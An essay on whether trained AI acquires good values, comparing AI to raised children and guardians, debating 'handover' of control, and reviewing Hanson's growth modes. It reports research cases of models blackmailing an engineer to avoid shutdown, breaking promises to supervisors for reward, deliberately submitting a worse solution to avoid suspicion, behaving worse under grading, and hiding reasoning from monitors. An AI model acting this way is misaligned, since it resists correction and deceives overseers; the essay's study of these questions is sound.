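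This is a good reply to the claim that power-seeking is certain, but it gives less reason to think power-seeking is unlikely, since humans also have mixed motives and many seek power anyway. Today's models may also be a poor guide to later ones, because companies increasingly train AI to finish long tasks, which could reward single-mindedness.

### Grown rather than built

Researchers often say that AI models are "grown, not built", a phrase that Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains. Engineers start with a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers, and have it predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right words more likely. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (often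 software) scores the attempts, and the program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. No engineer writes code that makes the model honest, and it is very hard to find its honesty by examining the finished network.

Some developers do write values down. Anthropic trains its model Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. But the document works more like a book that parents give a child than like a computer program, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

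AI models grown this way turn out to be surprisingly like people. In its account of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic says that human-like behaviour is the default, and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. Some researchers find this very encouraging. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that one of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough to align AI, which means making its goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. He points out that models trained on human writing now understand human values "fairly innately". In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether machines would ever understand them.

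Understanding values is different from having them, though. A con artist, for example, has to understand what his victims care about. On both Hume's and Kant's views, a more intelligent machine should understand right and wrong better. The two views differ only on whether the machine would then act on that understanding.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model choose what to reinforce in itself. The model answered questions about itself and moral dilemmas, then gave each of its answers a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but they produced very different personas, including one that professed love for the universe, a Communist Party loyalist, and one that praised its own answers as complete and well structured. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model this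 small reasons too poorly for the results to count against Kant. But the experiment does suggest that a mind left to shape itself won't necessarily become good.

### Bringing up a machine

If nobody can write values into a machine, perhaps people should raise it as they would a child. In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, a company sells digital creatures that learn as children do. When the company goes out of business, a few owners go on raising theirs for years. The heroine, a former zookeeper, comes to think that it takes twenty years to teach the common sense that people get from twenty years in the world. The philosopher Catherine Stinson discusses the novella in her essay *Raising an AI Teenager*.

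The comparison is good in some ways, because parents can't write values into a child either. They praise, scold, explain and set an example, but they see only what the child does, so they can't be sure whether the child has learned to be good or merely not to get caught. Chiang's heroine was too pessimistic about how quickly AI could learn common sense. Today's models get a good deal of it from a few months of training on text, though it is much less clear whether they can get a conscience as quickly.

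The results of an upbringing also depend on what the child is born with. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son, treating the two as similarly as they could. Gua learned to use a spoon but never to speak, and the Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months. Good parenting works on a brain that already has a capacity for affection and sympathy, which evolved over millions of years. An AI has no such biology. Its training on human writing may partly make up for this, but people have relied on such training for only a few years, far less time than they have relied on the biology.

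Children are also weak while they learn. The psychologist Richard Tremblay found that people are most physically aggressive as toddlers. Adults keep knives and guns away from them, and most learn to control themselves long before they can do serious damage. A machine's abilities might outgrow its self-control in months, or perhaps even faster in an intelligence explosion.

Children also depend for many years on the people who teach them. They need their parents' food and want their love, so they have reasons to get along with them even before they care about right and wrong. A machine depends on its developers only while they control its computers.

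Finally, children grow up among others who are about as strong as they are. Jean Piaget, who watched Swiss children play marbles, thought they learned fairness more from one another than from adults, because a child who cheats an equal soon has nobody to play with. A superintelligence might have no human equals. Other machines could be its equals, but they might learn to be fair to each other without being fair to us, as the children of aristocrats often learned to treat each other fairly but not commoners.

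### Teaching the reasons

Experiments can now test parts of the comparison. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in invented dilemmas. In one, the model reads emails revealing that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail the engineer. Other dilemmas involved sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

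Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do wrong in very similar situations. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its refusal in terms of its values, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The AI refused in both sets of examples, so the difference came from the explanations.

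Kutasov and colleagues' best training material consisted of conversations in which a person with an ethical problem asks for advice and gets a thoughtful answer. The AI faced no dilemmas of its own in them. This material reduced misbehaviour about as far as the largest set of examples modelled on the test but used only a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader check of its conduct. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

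Chloe Li and colleagues trained two identical models to express the same tastes in cheese, as The Decoder reported in *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*. One was first trained on documents that attributed these tastes to a fondness for American things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a concern for affordability. The first model then leaned towards pro-American views on policy, while the second tended to favour inexpensive art and fashion. The same behaviour can come from different values, and giving reasons can help a learner tell which values lie behind it. Psychologists have similarly found that parents who explain how bad behaviour hurts other people tend to have children with a stronger conscience (though this may be partly because such children are easier to reason with).

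Greater intelligence did not cause any of this. The evidence on whether conduct improves with capability is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4, the larger and more capable model, was more prone to this misbehaviour than Sonnet 4, yet Claude Opus 4.5, which is more capable than either, scored zero. Anthropic had changed its training before Opus 4.5, which is the obvious explanation for the improvement.

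The improvements survived later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, but Kutasov and colleagues don't expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. They also say their tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour in situations they haven't thought of.

### One model at two ages

The closest thing to watching a single AI grow up is comparing versions of it from different points in its training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of OpenAI's o3 that had been trained for ability but not for safety. It examines whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or what its grader would reward. These are normally hard to tell apart, because a good grader rewards what the developers intended.

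To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the reverse is true. They then gave each copy a task it couldn't finish without a certain tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

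| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise more often than the early one when it expected a reward for doing so, and less often when it expected a reward for honesty. It is therefore hard to call the late version more or less honest overall, but it had become much more responsive to what it thought would score well. The exact figures need some care, because the documents talked a lot about honesty and probably made both versions more honest than usual. But the gap between the copies expecting these different rewards grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by the same researchers,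 reports a similar change in a test about falsifying records.

They also used harmless preferences about how to write computer code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little, so it had not just become more obedient in general.

Better judgement may not come with greater ability. Some teenagers keep the rules only when someone is likely to check. A more capable model that behaved this way would do better on tests of its values, because it would be better at working out what the testers wanted. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious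 if anyone checks".

The finding may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the details of training and isn't an automatic result of growing more capable. The o3 versions had also received no safety training. Ordinary tests can't easily show whether such training would have given them better values or only taught them that graders like honesty.

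### Why a trait spreads

Teun van der Weij and colleagues want to replace arguments about such changes with measurements. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), they present a mathematical framework for working out which pressures in training make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a formula that the geneticist George Price devised to describe evolution:

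$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

In training, $z$ is how strongly an answer shows some trait, $w$ is how much the training favours that answer, and a bar means an average. The first term measures selection, and is positive when answers with the trait tend to score well, for whatever reason. The second term measures how the trait itself changes as it is passed on.

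Suppose a model gives 100 answers to maths problems, and 40 of them are boastful. Of the boastful answers, 30 are correct, and so are 30 of the 60 modest ones. If training kept only the correct answers, the boastful share would rise from 40 per cent to 50. Boasting doesn't help anyone do maths, but it would spread without anyone choosing it, because it happened to go with correct answers.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the idea by following three patterns of activity inside a model as it learned to solve school maths problems. The direction in which selection moved each pattern was associated with whether the pattern went with high or low scores at the start. The patterns levelled off early, while the model kept improving at maths. Ability and character can evidently change over different periods, even within one course of training.

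Reward-seeking may have a particular advantage in this kind of selection. If training includes a thousand kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one of them is reinforced one time in a thousand, but a habit of working out what the grader will reward could be reinforced every time. *Physics of RL* studies this with a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at first. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that more variety favours such strategies when the total amount of training is fixed. But developers also use varied training to make a model good at many things, and Kutasov and colleagues found that varied safety training improved behaviour. Similarly, a child with many teachers may learn a great deal from them and also learn how to please them.

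### How far does good behaviour spread?

No developer can train a model on every situation it will meet, so a lot depends on whether good behaviour carries over to new ones. Some results are encouraging. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, OpenAI added to a model's training a small number of realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health conversations alone also made it less likely to cheat on unrelated tasks.

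Bad behaviour can spread just as widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with security holes. The model then recommended theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Some people in AI safety found this hopeful, because teaching a model a few good habits might likewise make it good in general.

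A later experiment makes this less likely to work by itself. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, which encouraged cheating. The resulting model cheated readily on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the normal model elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused. It seemed to have a separate character for tests. People are a little like this too, but nobody would trust a person with the future if their ethics lapsed whenever they thought they were being graded.

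In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, takes the more pessimistic view that alignment training often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' results, because the obvious method generalised poorly and they had to find others that generalised well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas much like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

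The best of today's models may already have better values than many people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers whether he would rather trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection or what an average human would. He finds it a close call and says he would probably pick Claude, though he is still very worried about future models.

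More capable models can be harder to supervise, which is one reason to share his worry. Developers now check a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Parents also see less of what their children think as the children get older, but by then most parents have had many years to learn their children's character.

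## If AI is our child or our guardian, is that good for people?

Parents who raise a child well still have to live alongside the adult it becomes. Similarly, if developers managed to give AI good values, people would still have to share the world with minds far more capable than their own. Some writers expect AI to take our place, as children eventually take their parents'. Others hope it will look after us as if we were children, though neither comparison involves people growing up.

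### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) is the best-known case for seeing AI as humanity's offspring. People inherit both genes and culture, and Moravec thought culture had become increasingly important. Knowledge isn't passed on through DNA, so once machines can learn it and add to it by themselves, it can survive and grow without people. He expected us to benefit from the machines' labour for a time. Then they would leave to seek their fortunes while we, "their aged parents, silently fade away". He thought very little need be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us.

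The successor view holds that it can be good for machines to replace humanity as children replace parents. Few people hold it outright, but some powerful people have come close. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that humans will be the first species to design its own descendants. He guessed that humans would either serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or merge with the machines, which he preferred. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, notes that Elon Musk now uses the same metaphor, and describes the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a bootloader.

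A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. It has no other purpose, and nobody minds when it stops. Parents have lives of their own, so comparing humanity to a parent gives much less reason to be relaxed about humanity disappearing than comparing it to a bootloader does.

The family comparison is most persuasive in explaining why we might care what happens to machines. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asks people who would care about an adopted child's future whether they would also care about a child they had built from electronic parts. If we can care about an adopted child, shared DNA can't be what matters. I think that is right, but it only shows that we could love such a machine, and people who love their children don't usually want everyone else to die out.

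Moravec's comparison also gets the cause of the parents' death wrong. Parents die of old age, whether or not they have children. Humanity has no such natural lifespan. If it faded away after building its successors, it would probably be because the successors had taken the resources it needed, or because people had stopped having children. And when human parents die, the human family carries on. If humanity died out, that family would end, and what it owned would go to successors who were brilliant but not part of the family.

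### Are we just afraid of our descendants?

Robin Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. In essays such as *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argues that values have changed greatly over the centuries and would keep changing without AI. A devout farmer from 1500 would be appalled by how most of us treat religion, rank and sex, but few of us think he should have had the power to stop us. Hanson asks why, if we accept that our human descendants will have strange values, it is so much worse if our descendants are machines, since we make them and they learn from what we have written.

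Our approval of past changes is weaker evidence than it looks, because we judge those changes by the values they gave us, just as adults judge growing up by the values they grew into. The farmer had good reason to be afraid by his own standards. Hanson has shown that we should treat human and machine descendants consistently, but we could do that by worrying more about the humans instead of less about the machines.

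The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, replying to Hanson in *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?* (2024), points out that people who fear an AI takeover object to being killed or robbed, and would object just as much if humans did it. They needn't object to AIs for being different. This fear differs from old people's dislike of their grandchildren's music, because old people don't expect their grandchildren to kill them.

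Children also inherit much from their parents without anyone planning it. A farmer in 1500 loved his children, got bored in church and laughed at jokes, as people do today, because our brains are much the same as his. Values changed over those five centuries, but human nature stayed nearly the same. Machines don't have human brains, and whatever they pick up of our nature from human writing might not last through many generations of machines that redesign themselves.

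If AI is our child, it also matters whether it inherits consciousness. Parents can be confident that their baby feels things because they feel things themselves and the baby has the same kind of body. We can't reason this way about machines. Asking them wouldn't settle the question either, because a system trained on human descriptions of feelings would describe feelings well whether or not it had any. If our machine heirs felt nothing, the future could be what Bostrom calls, in *Superintelligence*, "a Disneyland without children", full of economic and technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

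### How different may a descendant be?

Machines could be conscious and peaceful but still want different things from us. Carlsmith's essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) is about how much difference we should be able to accept. The title refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's deep distrust of the idea that nature or intelligence will be good by itself. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence that pursued even slightly wrong values hard enough would create a nearly worthless world. Carlsmith asks why this distrust should stop at machines, since people also differ from one another in their values.

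Suppose two sisters both care about happiness and wild nature, but one cares slightly more about happiness. With ordinary incomes, they give to the same charities and hardly notice the difference. If each had a galaxy, one would fill every planet with happy minds, the other would leave nearly all of hers wild, and each would think her sister had wasted a galaxy. If small differences matter this much, people have reason to fear almost anyone, including their own grandchildren, who has enough power.

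Carlsmith doesn't conclude that we should stop worrying about AI. One way out is to hope that people's values would become much more alike if everyone had time to reflect, as Yudkowsky's idea of a shared human psychology suggests. Another is to decide that slightly different values are not so disastrous, which would make machine descendants less frightening too.

Grandchildren normally live among millions of other people's grandchildren and have to bargain with them, rather than each controlling a galaxy, so no one person's odd values decide everything. Parental goodwill also seems to depend on how a child treats others. Most parents can forgive a child for changing religion or moving to the other side of the world, but not for enslaving the neighbours, even if the child still shares all their tastes. By this standard, machines could differ from us a great deal and still deserve our goodwill,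 as long as they felt something and left room for others. But such descendants would also leave room for us, so we wouldn't have to fade away.

### Hinton's mother and baby

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that AI should be like a mother to people, rather than their child. He told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that any sufficiently intelligent AI would soon want to stay alive and gain more control, and that people who hope to dominate such machines will fail because the machines will be much cleverer. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He therefore suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even when it was far more powerful. He thought most such AIs wouldn't want to remove the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die, but he admitted that he didn't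 know how to build it.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, at the same conference, thought this was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly head of OpenAI, preferred to aim for cooperation between people and AI. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, was more sympathetic and thought Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of his own. LeCun wants to build machines that can only pursue goals people give them, within fixed limits that include empathy. But such a machine would be more like a servant than a mother, because a baby doesn't set its mother's goals.

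Hinton's example is also not enough to support his argument. A baby can get its mother to feed and comfort it by crying, but it can't choose where the family lives. A mother's care has also often depended on circumstances. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected evidence from many societies of mothers who abandoned newborns when food or help was short. Maternal instinct is strong enough to keep most babies alive, but a similar instinct in AI would need to be more reliable, because there is only one humanity to protect.

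A good mother also wants her child to need her less. There is an evolutionary reason for this, since she passes on her genes only if the child grows up to have children of its own. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1974 that mothers and their young would often disagree about when to stop feeding, because the mother gains by saving her strength for the next baby. A guardian AI would have neither of these reasons to let people become independent. If its builders gave it only the goal of keeping us safe, it might never let anyone take a risk such as climbing a mountain.

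In *Would you prefer the money-crazed or the power-mad?*, Tim Worstall quotes C. S. Lewis, who thought it might be better to live under robber barons than under busybodies. Lewis reasoned that a robber baron is sometimes satisfied, while people who torment us for our own good do so with a clear conscience and never stop. This problem would be worse with an AI guardian that never got tired.

Its builders could also try to make it want us to be independent, but it is hard to say what that would mean. Children become independent by growing as capable as their parents. People could become as capable as a superintelligence only by becoming posthuman, if at all. Otherwise, the guardian would have to hold back and let people make decisions that it could make better. Parents of adult children often do this, so a mother with adult children might be a better model for AI than a mother with a baby.

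### Should people hand over control?

Between October and December 2026, people in AI publicly debated this question, usually under the name "handover", which means humanity deliberately giving AI systems lasting authority over its future. Scott Alexander defends handover in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He distinguishes it from the successor view, whose supporters want AI to rule at humanity's expense and are, he says, exactly what AI safety is against. People who favour handover put human interests first, but think well-aligned AIs in charge might serve those interests best.

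Alexander compares the state to a service provider. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people do, we would let them, and he sees no reason to treat lawmaking differently. He sets out five proposals in order of strength, and four of them show how many different arrangements "handover" can mean.

The weakest is "Kemalist AI". A would-be tyrant today needs workers and soldiers, who may refuse to obey. Once machines do both jobs, a president or a small group of officials could seize power without anyone's help. Alexander proposes building AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy instead of to any person. This is already a kind of handover, because the last defence of democracy would be the machines' values. The name presumably refers to the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. That army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and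 1980, so the comparison also points to the risk that guardians of democracy will misjudge when it is in danger.

In "President Claude", Alexander imagines that a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for office, and that the 2028 ballot has four well-known politicians and a future version of Claude. This Claude is wiser, kinder and more honest than any of the politicians, and its policies are closer to yours. He asks whether you would really vote against it because it is made of silicon. I doubt that silicon should disqualify it, but real voters wouldn't know that it was perfectly aligned, as we do in the example. Some models already behave better when they think someone is grading them, and a candidate in an election always knows that voters are judging it.

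The "Parliament of Angels" gives every citizen a personal AI trained on their political views. These AIs spend thousands of hours negotiating with one another and vote as their citizens would if better informed. Citizens can override their own AI and vote directly.

Alexander calls the strongest version "God". If people built a godlike AI and were convinced it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They could ask it to arrange things as it saw fit.

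The comparison with a service provider works well for the parliament but badly for the god, because nobody could dismiss the god. You can replace rubbish collectors who do a bad job. Similarly, citizens could overrule the angels and perhaps vote out President Claude.

### The replies

Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she wrote her reply, and she was struck by how calmly people there talked about handover. One man who builds AI at a large company told her he would prefer a different outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. She doubts that anyone could establish that a god was benevolent, and asks what democracy would mean under one and when most of humanity would get to agree to handover. She also thinks defenders of handover have no good explanation of how people would still be useful to one another.

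Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denies that an AI could be aligned with humanity, even in principle. He thinks that each person has competing wishes, and that the wishes within a society conflict even more. No ruler can satisfy them all, so a permanent settlement creates permanent losers, who he thinks are right to reject it. He was about to become a father when he wrote this, and wanted his answer, "I do not consent," on record.

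Zhou's argument is similar to Carlsmith's point about human values, but Zhou draws a political lesson from it. Ordinary democracy also has losers, but they accept losing partly because they can try again at the next election. The argument is therefore strongest against arrangements that nobody can undo, and weaker against the Parliament of Angels, where people could go on disagreeing and changing their minds.

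Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, explains how control could pass to AI without anyone choosing it. In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture published by Hyperdimensional, he imagines a company whose AI does everything better than people do. Human managers only slow it down, so the company's owners stop interfering, and so do its competitors' owners. Each decision makes sense, but together they leave people as passengers in a very nice car that somebody else is driving. Ball hates this prospect. He doesn't lose his standing as a citizen just because his neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason to lose it to a cleverer machine. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence gives a right to rule, though it leaves open how a company that keeps its human managers could survive.

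The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks nobody else has an answer to that either, and he calls the companies' position "The Plan is No Plan". On his blog thezvi, he argues that every alternative to handover so far, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. Boaz Barak, for example, wants people to keep control by using monitoring and trustworthy AIs to hold back dangerous ones. Mowshowitz likes Barak's post but points out that the plan needs a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

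His argument is a challenge that someone may yet answer. But if Ball is right about competition, wanting to keep people in charge isn't enough to do it. Whether people could agree not to build superintelligence is a further question, which depends on how far anyone can steer AI development.

### What Amodei and Altman said

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints his post in full. He wrote that for thousands of years advocates of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions, and that the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI. He had mixed views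 on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but thought this would often save lives.

Some people don't believe him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders who order humans around. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reports that an old Anthropic slide described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from plainer statements by other leaders of the company. But Amodei's prediction doesn't show that he wanted AI to lead humans, and the slide was his co-founder Jared Kaplan's. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion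 that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) also reports that Amodei said people should in many cases stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Earlier in the month, Altman wrote that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement should ultimately limit AI progress, as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports. If he means it, and nobody finds a way to keep control of a superintelligence, he is committed to Mowshowitz's remaining option. He has also said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future is "a terrible sales pitch". In 2017 he had a different hope, that people would merge with the machines and so avoid being left behind.

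Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but the two can overlap. An AI that sets interest rates, assigns hospital beds and plans the electricity supply is doing three tasks that make up a large part of what governments do.

### A contented person in permanent care

Suppose that in 2070 a forty-year-old woman named Elena lives in a world governed by a kind and competent AI. It keeps her healthy, gives her a good income and settles disputes fairly. She has close friends, two children and a large garden, and she can live where she likes and say what she likes. But neither she nor anyone else can ever change how the AI governs. She knows this and doesn't mind.

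If we judge by welfare, Elena is doing better than almost anyone who has ever lived. The main doubt is whether real people would stay as contented as she is. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin encouraged residents on one floor of a nursing home to make their own decisions and gave each a plant to look after. On another floor, the staff promised to take care of everything, including the plants. After three weeks, the residents with more responsibility were happier and more active. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

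This suggests that people benefit from having things to be responsible for, but a plant is a very small responsibility. A good guardian could leave people much larger ones, and Elena already has children and a garden. But it couldn't easily give her the feeling that her work is needed. Amodei has the same worry. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reports his warning that people could end up comfortable but with little sense of achievement. Zhou mentions a friend who prompted Claude for a couple of days and set a world record for a computer-assisted run through the game *Pokémon Blue*, which he had never tried before. It is hard to be very proud of a record set that way. But millions of people still love chess, even though computers have beaten the best players since 1997, so people can keep enjoying an activity after something else becomes much better at it.

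The effect on autonomy is more mixed. In her private life, Elena has more freedom than most people today, since she doesn't need to keep a job she hates. She has no say in how society is run, but a voter in a country of a hundred million people has little say either, so her individual loss is small. The loss to humanity as a group is enormous, because a hundred million voters together can replace a government and Elena's whole generation can't.

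The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that even Elena's private freedom is incomplete. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time, even if he never does. Elena's comfort likewise depends on the AI's continuing goodwill. Musk has predicted that people will be like pet Labradors to a superintelligence. A well-loved Labrador has an excellent life by the standard of welfare, but its owner doesn't raise it to be independent and decides whether it will have puppies.

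Whether Elena has consented depends on how the arrangement began. If she had asked the AI to manage her affairs and could change her mind, there would be little to object to. But suppose 70 per cent of adults voted for permanent handover in 2045, when she was fifteen. The other 30 per cent didn't agree, and she had no vote. Obsolete stresses the difference between individuals who hand over particular decisions and a few technologists who choose for everyone permanently. A referendum would be much better than that, but people who were too young to vote or not yet born still wouldn't have consented.

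Defenders of handover can answer that nobody agrees to the constitution they are born under. David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. But citizens of a democracy can at least change their government, and sometimes their constitution. Elena can't do either, and her contentment isn't consent, since she would probably be content whatever the vote had been.

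Parents make thousands of decisions for children who never agreed to them, and we think this is fine largely because it is temporary. Children need care while they learn to run their own lives. Permanent care for competent adults can't be justified this way, however kind it is. Elena's generation would need a way to take power back, and enough practice at governing to use it. The AI would therefore have to leave some important decisions to people, even when it would decide better.

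## Did earlier leaps in economic growth make life better?

Robin Hanson compares a singularity with earlier leaps in economic growth. Twice in the past, the human economy began to grow many times faster than before, and we know something about what happened to the people who lived through those changes. That is a short track record, but comparisons with children and mothers have none, because nobody has raised a superintelligence before.

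### From foragers to factories

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson describes history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a fairly steady rate. Over roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling about every quarter of a million years. After people began farming, the population doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Hanson calls the leaps to farming and to industry singularities, and thinks machines as intelligent as people could cause another.

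| Economy | Doubling time | Speed-up over the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times |
| The next one, if the leap is like the industrial one | 3 months | 60 times |
| The next one, if the leap is like the farming one | 3 weeks | 250 times |

The last two rows come from dividing fifteen years. Fifteen years is 180 months, and dividing that by 60 gives three months. It is also about 780 weeks, and dividing that by 250 gives about three weeks.

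Hanson's article instead gives "a week to a month", which is too short if we start from a doubling time of 15 years but roughly right if we start from about six. The six-year figure comes from his earlier and more technical paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fitted curves to estimates of world output since two million BC. In the version he preferred, the industrial economy was still speeding up and would eventually double every 6.3 years. Each mode had been about 150 to 240 times faster than the one before, so in the next mode the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year, and Hanson expects growth like this to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

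### How much can two leaps prove?

Three growth modes have only two leaps between them. Hanson gets a third by adding the evolution of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size about every 34 million years, but he admits that brain size isn't directly comparable with economic output. His data are also thin, since he relies on two population estimates for everything before 10,000 BC.

The forecast also changes a lot with the type of curve. Hanson tried adding four simple growth curves together, and they fitted the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. But with those curves the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. He then tested both versions by using only the data up to 1900 to forecast the twentieth century. World output actually grew 37-fold. His preferred version forecast 22-fold growth, and the other forecast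 35-fold.

In his preferred version, growth is also still speeding up in the 2020s, but world output has recently grown by roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who has modelled this kind of data says the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no more useful than loose verbal debate. Hanson concludes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode of growth within a century.

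Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* gives a better argument for very fast growth, one that doesn't depend on the pattern of earlier leaps. Factories can double the stock of machines in weeks or months, but new workers take about twenty years to grow up, and machines are little use without them. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the economy might double every month or so. This is a reason to take such growth seriously, provided that machines can do nearly every job.

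None of this shows that the growth would be good for anyone. For most of Hanson's series, "output" is little more than a count of people, because he assumes nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Output measured this way can rise for thousands of years without anyone's life improving.

### What farming did to the first farmers

The skeletons of early farmers offer some evidence about how they lived. People who are often hungry or ill as children tend to grow up shorter than they otherwise would. But height also depends heavily on genes, so a short skeleton might just be from someone whose parents were short.

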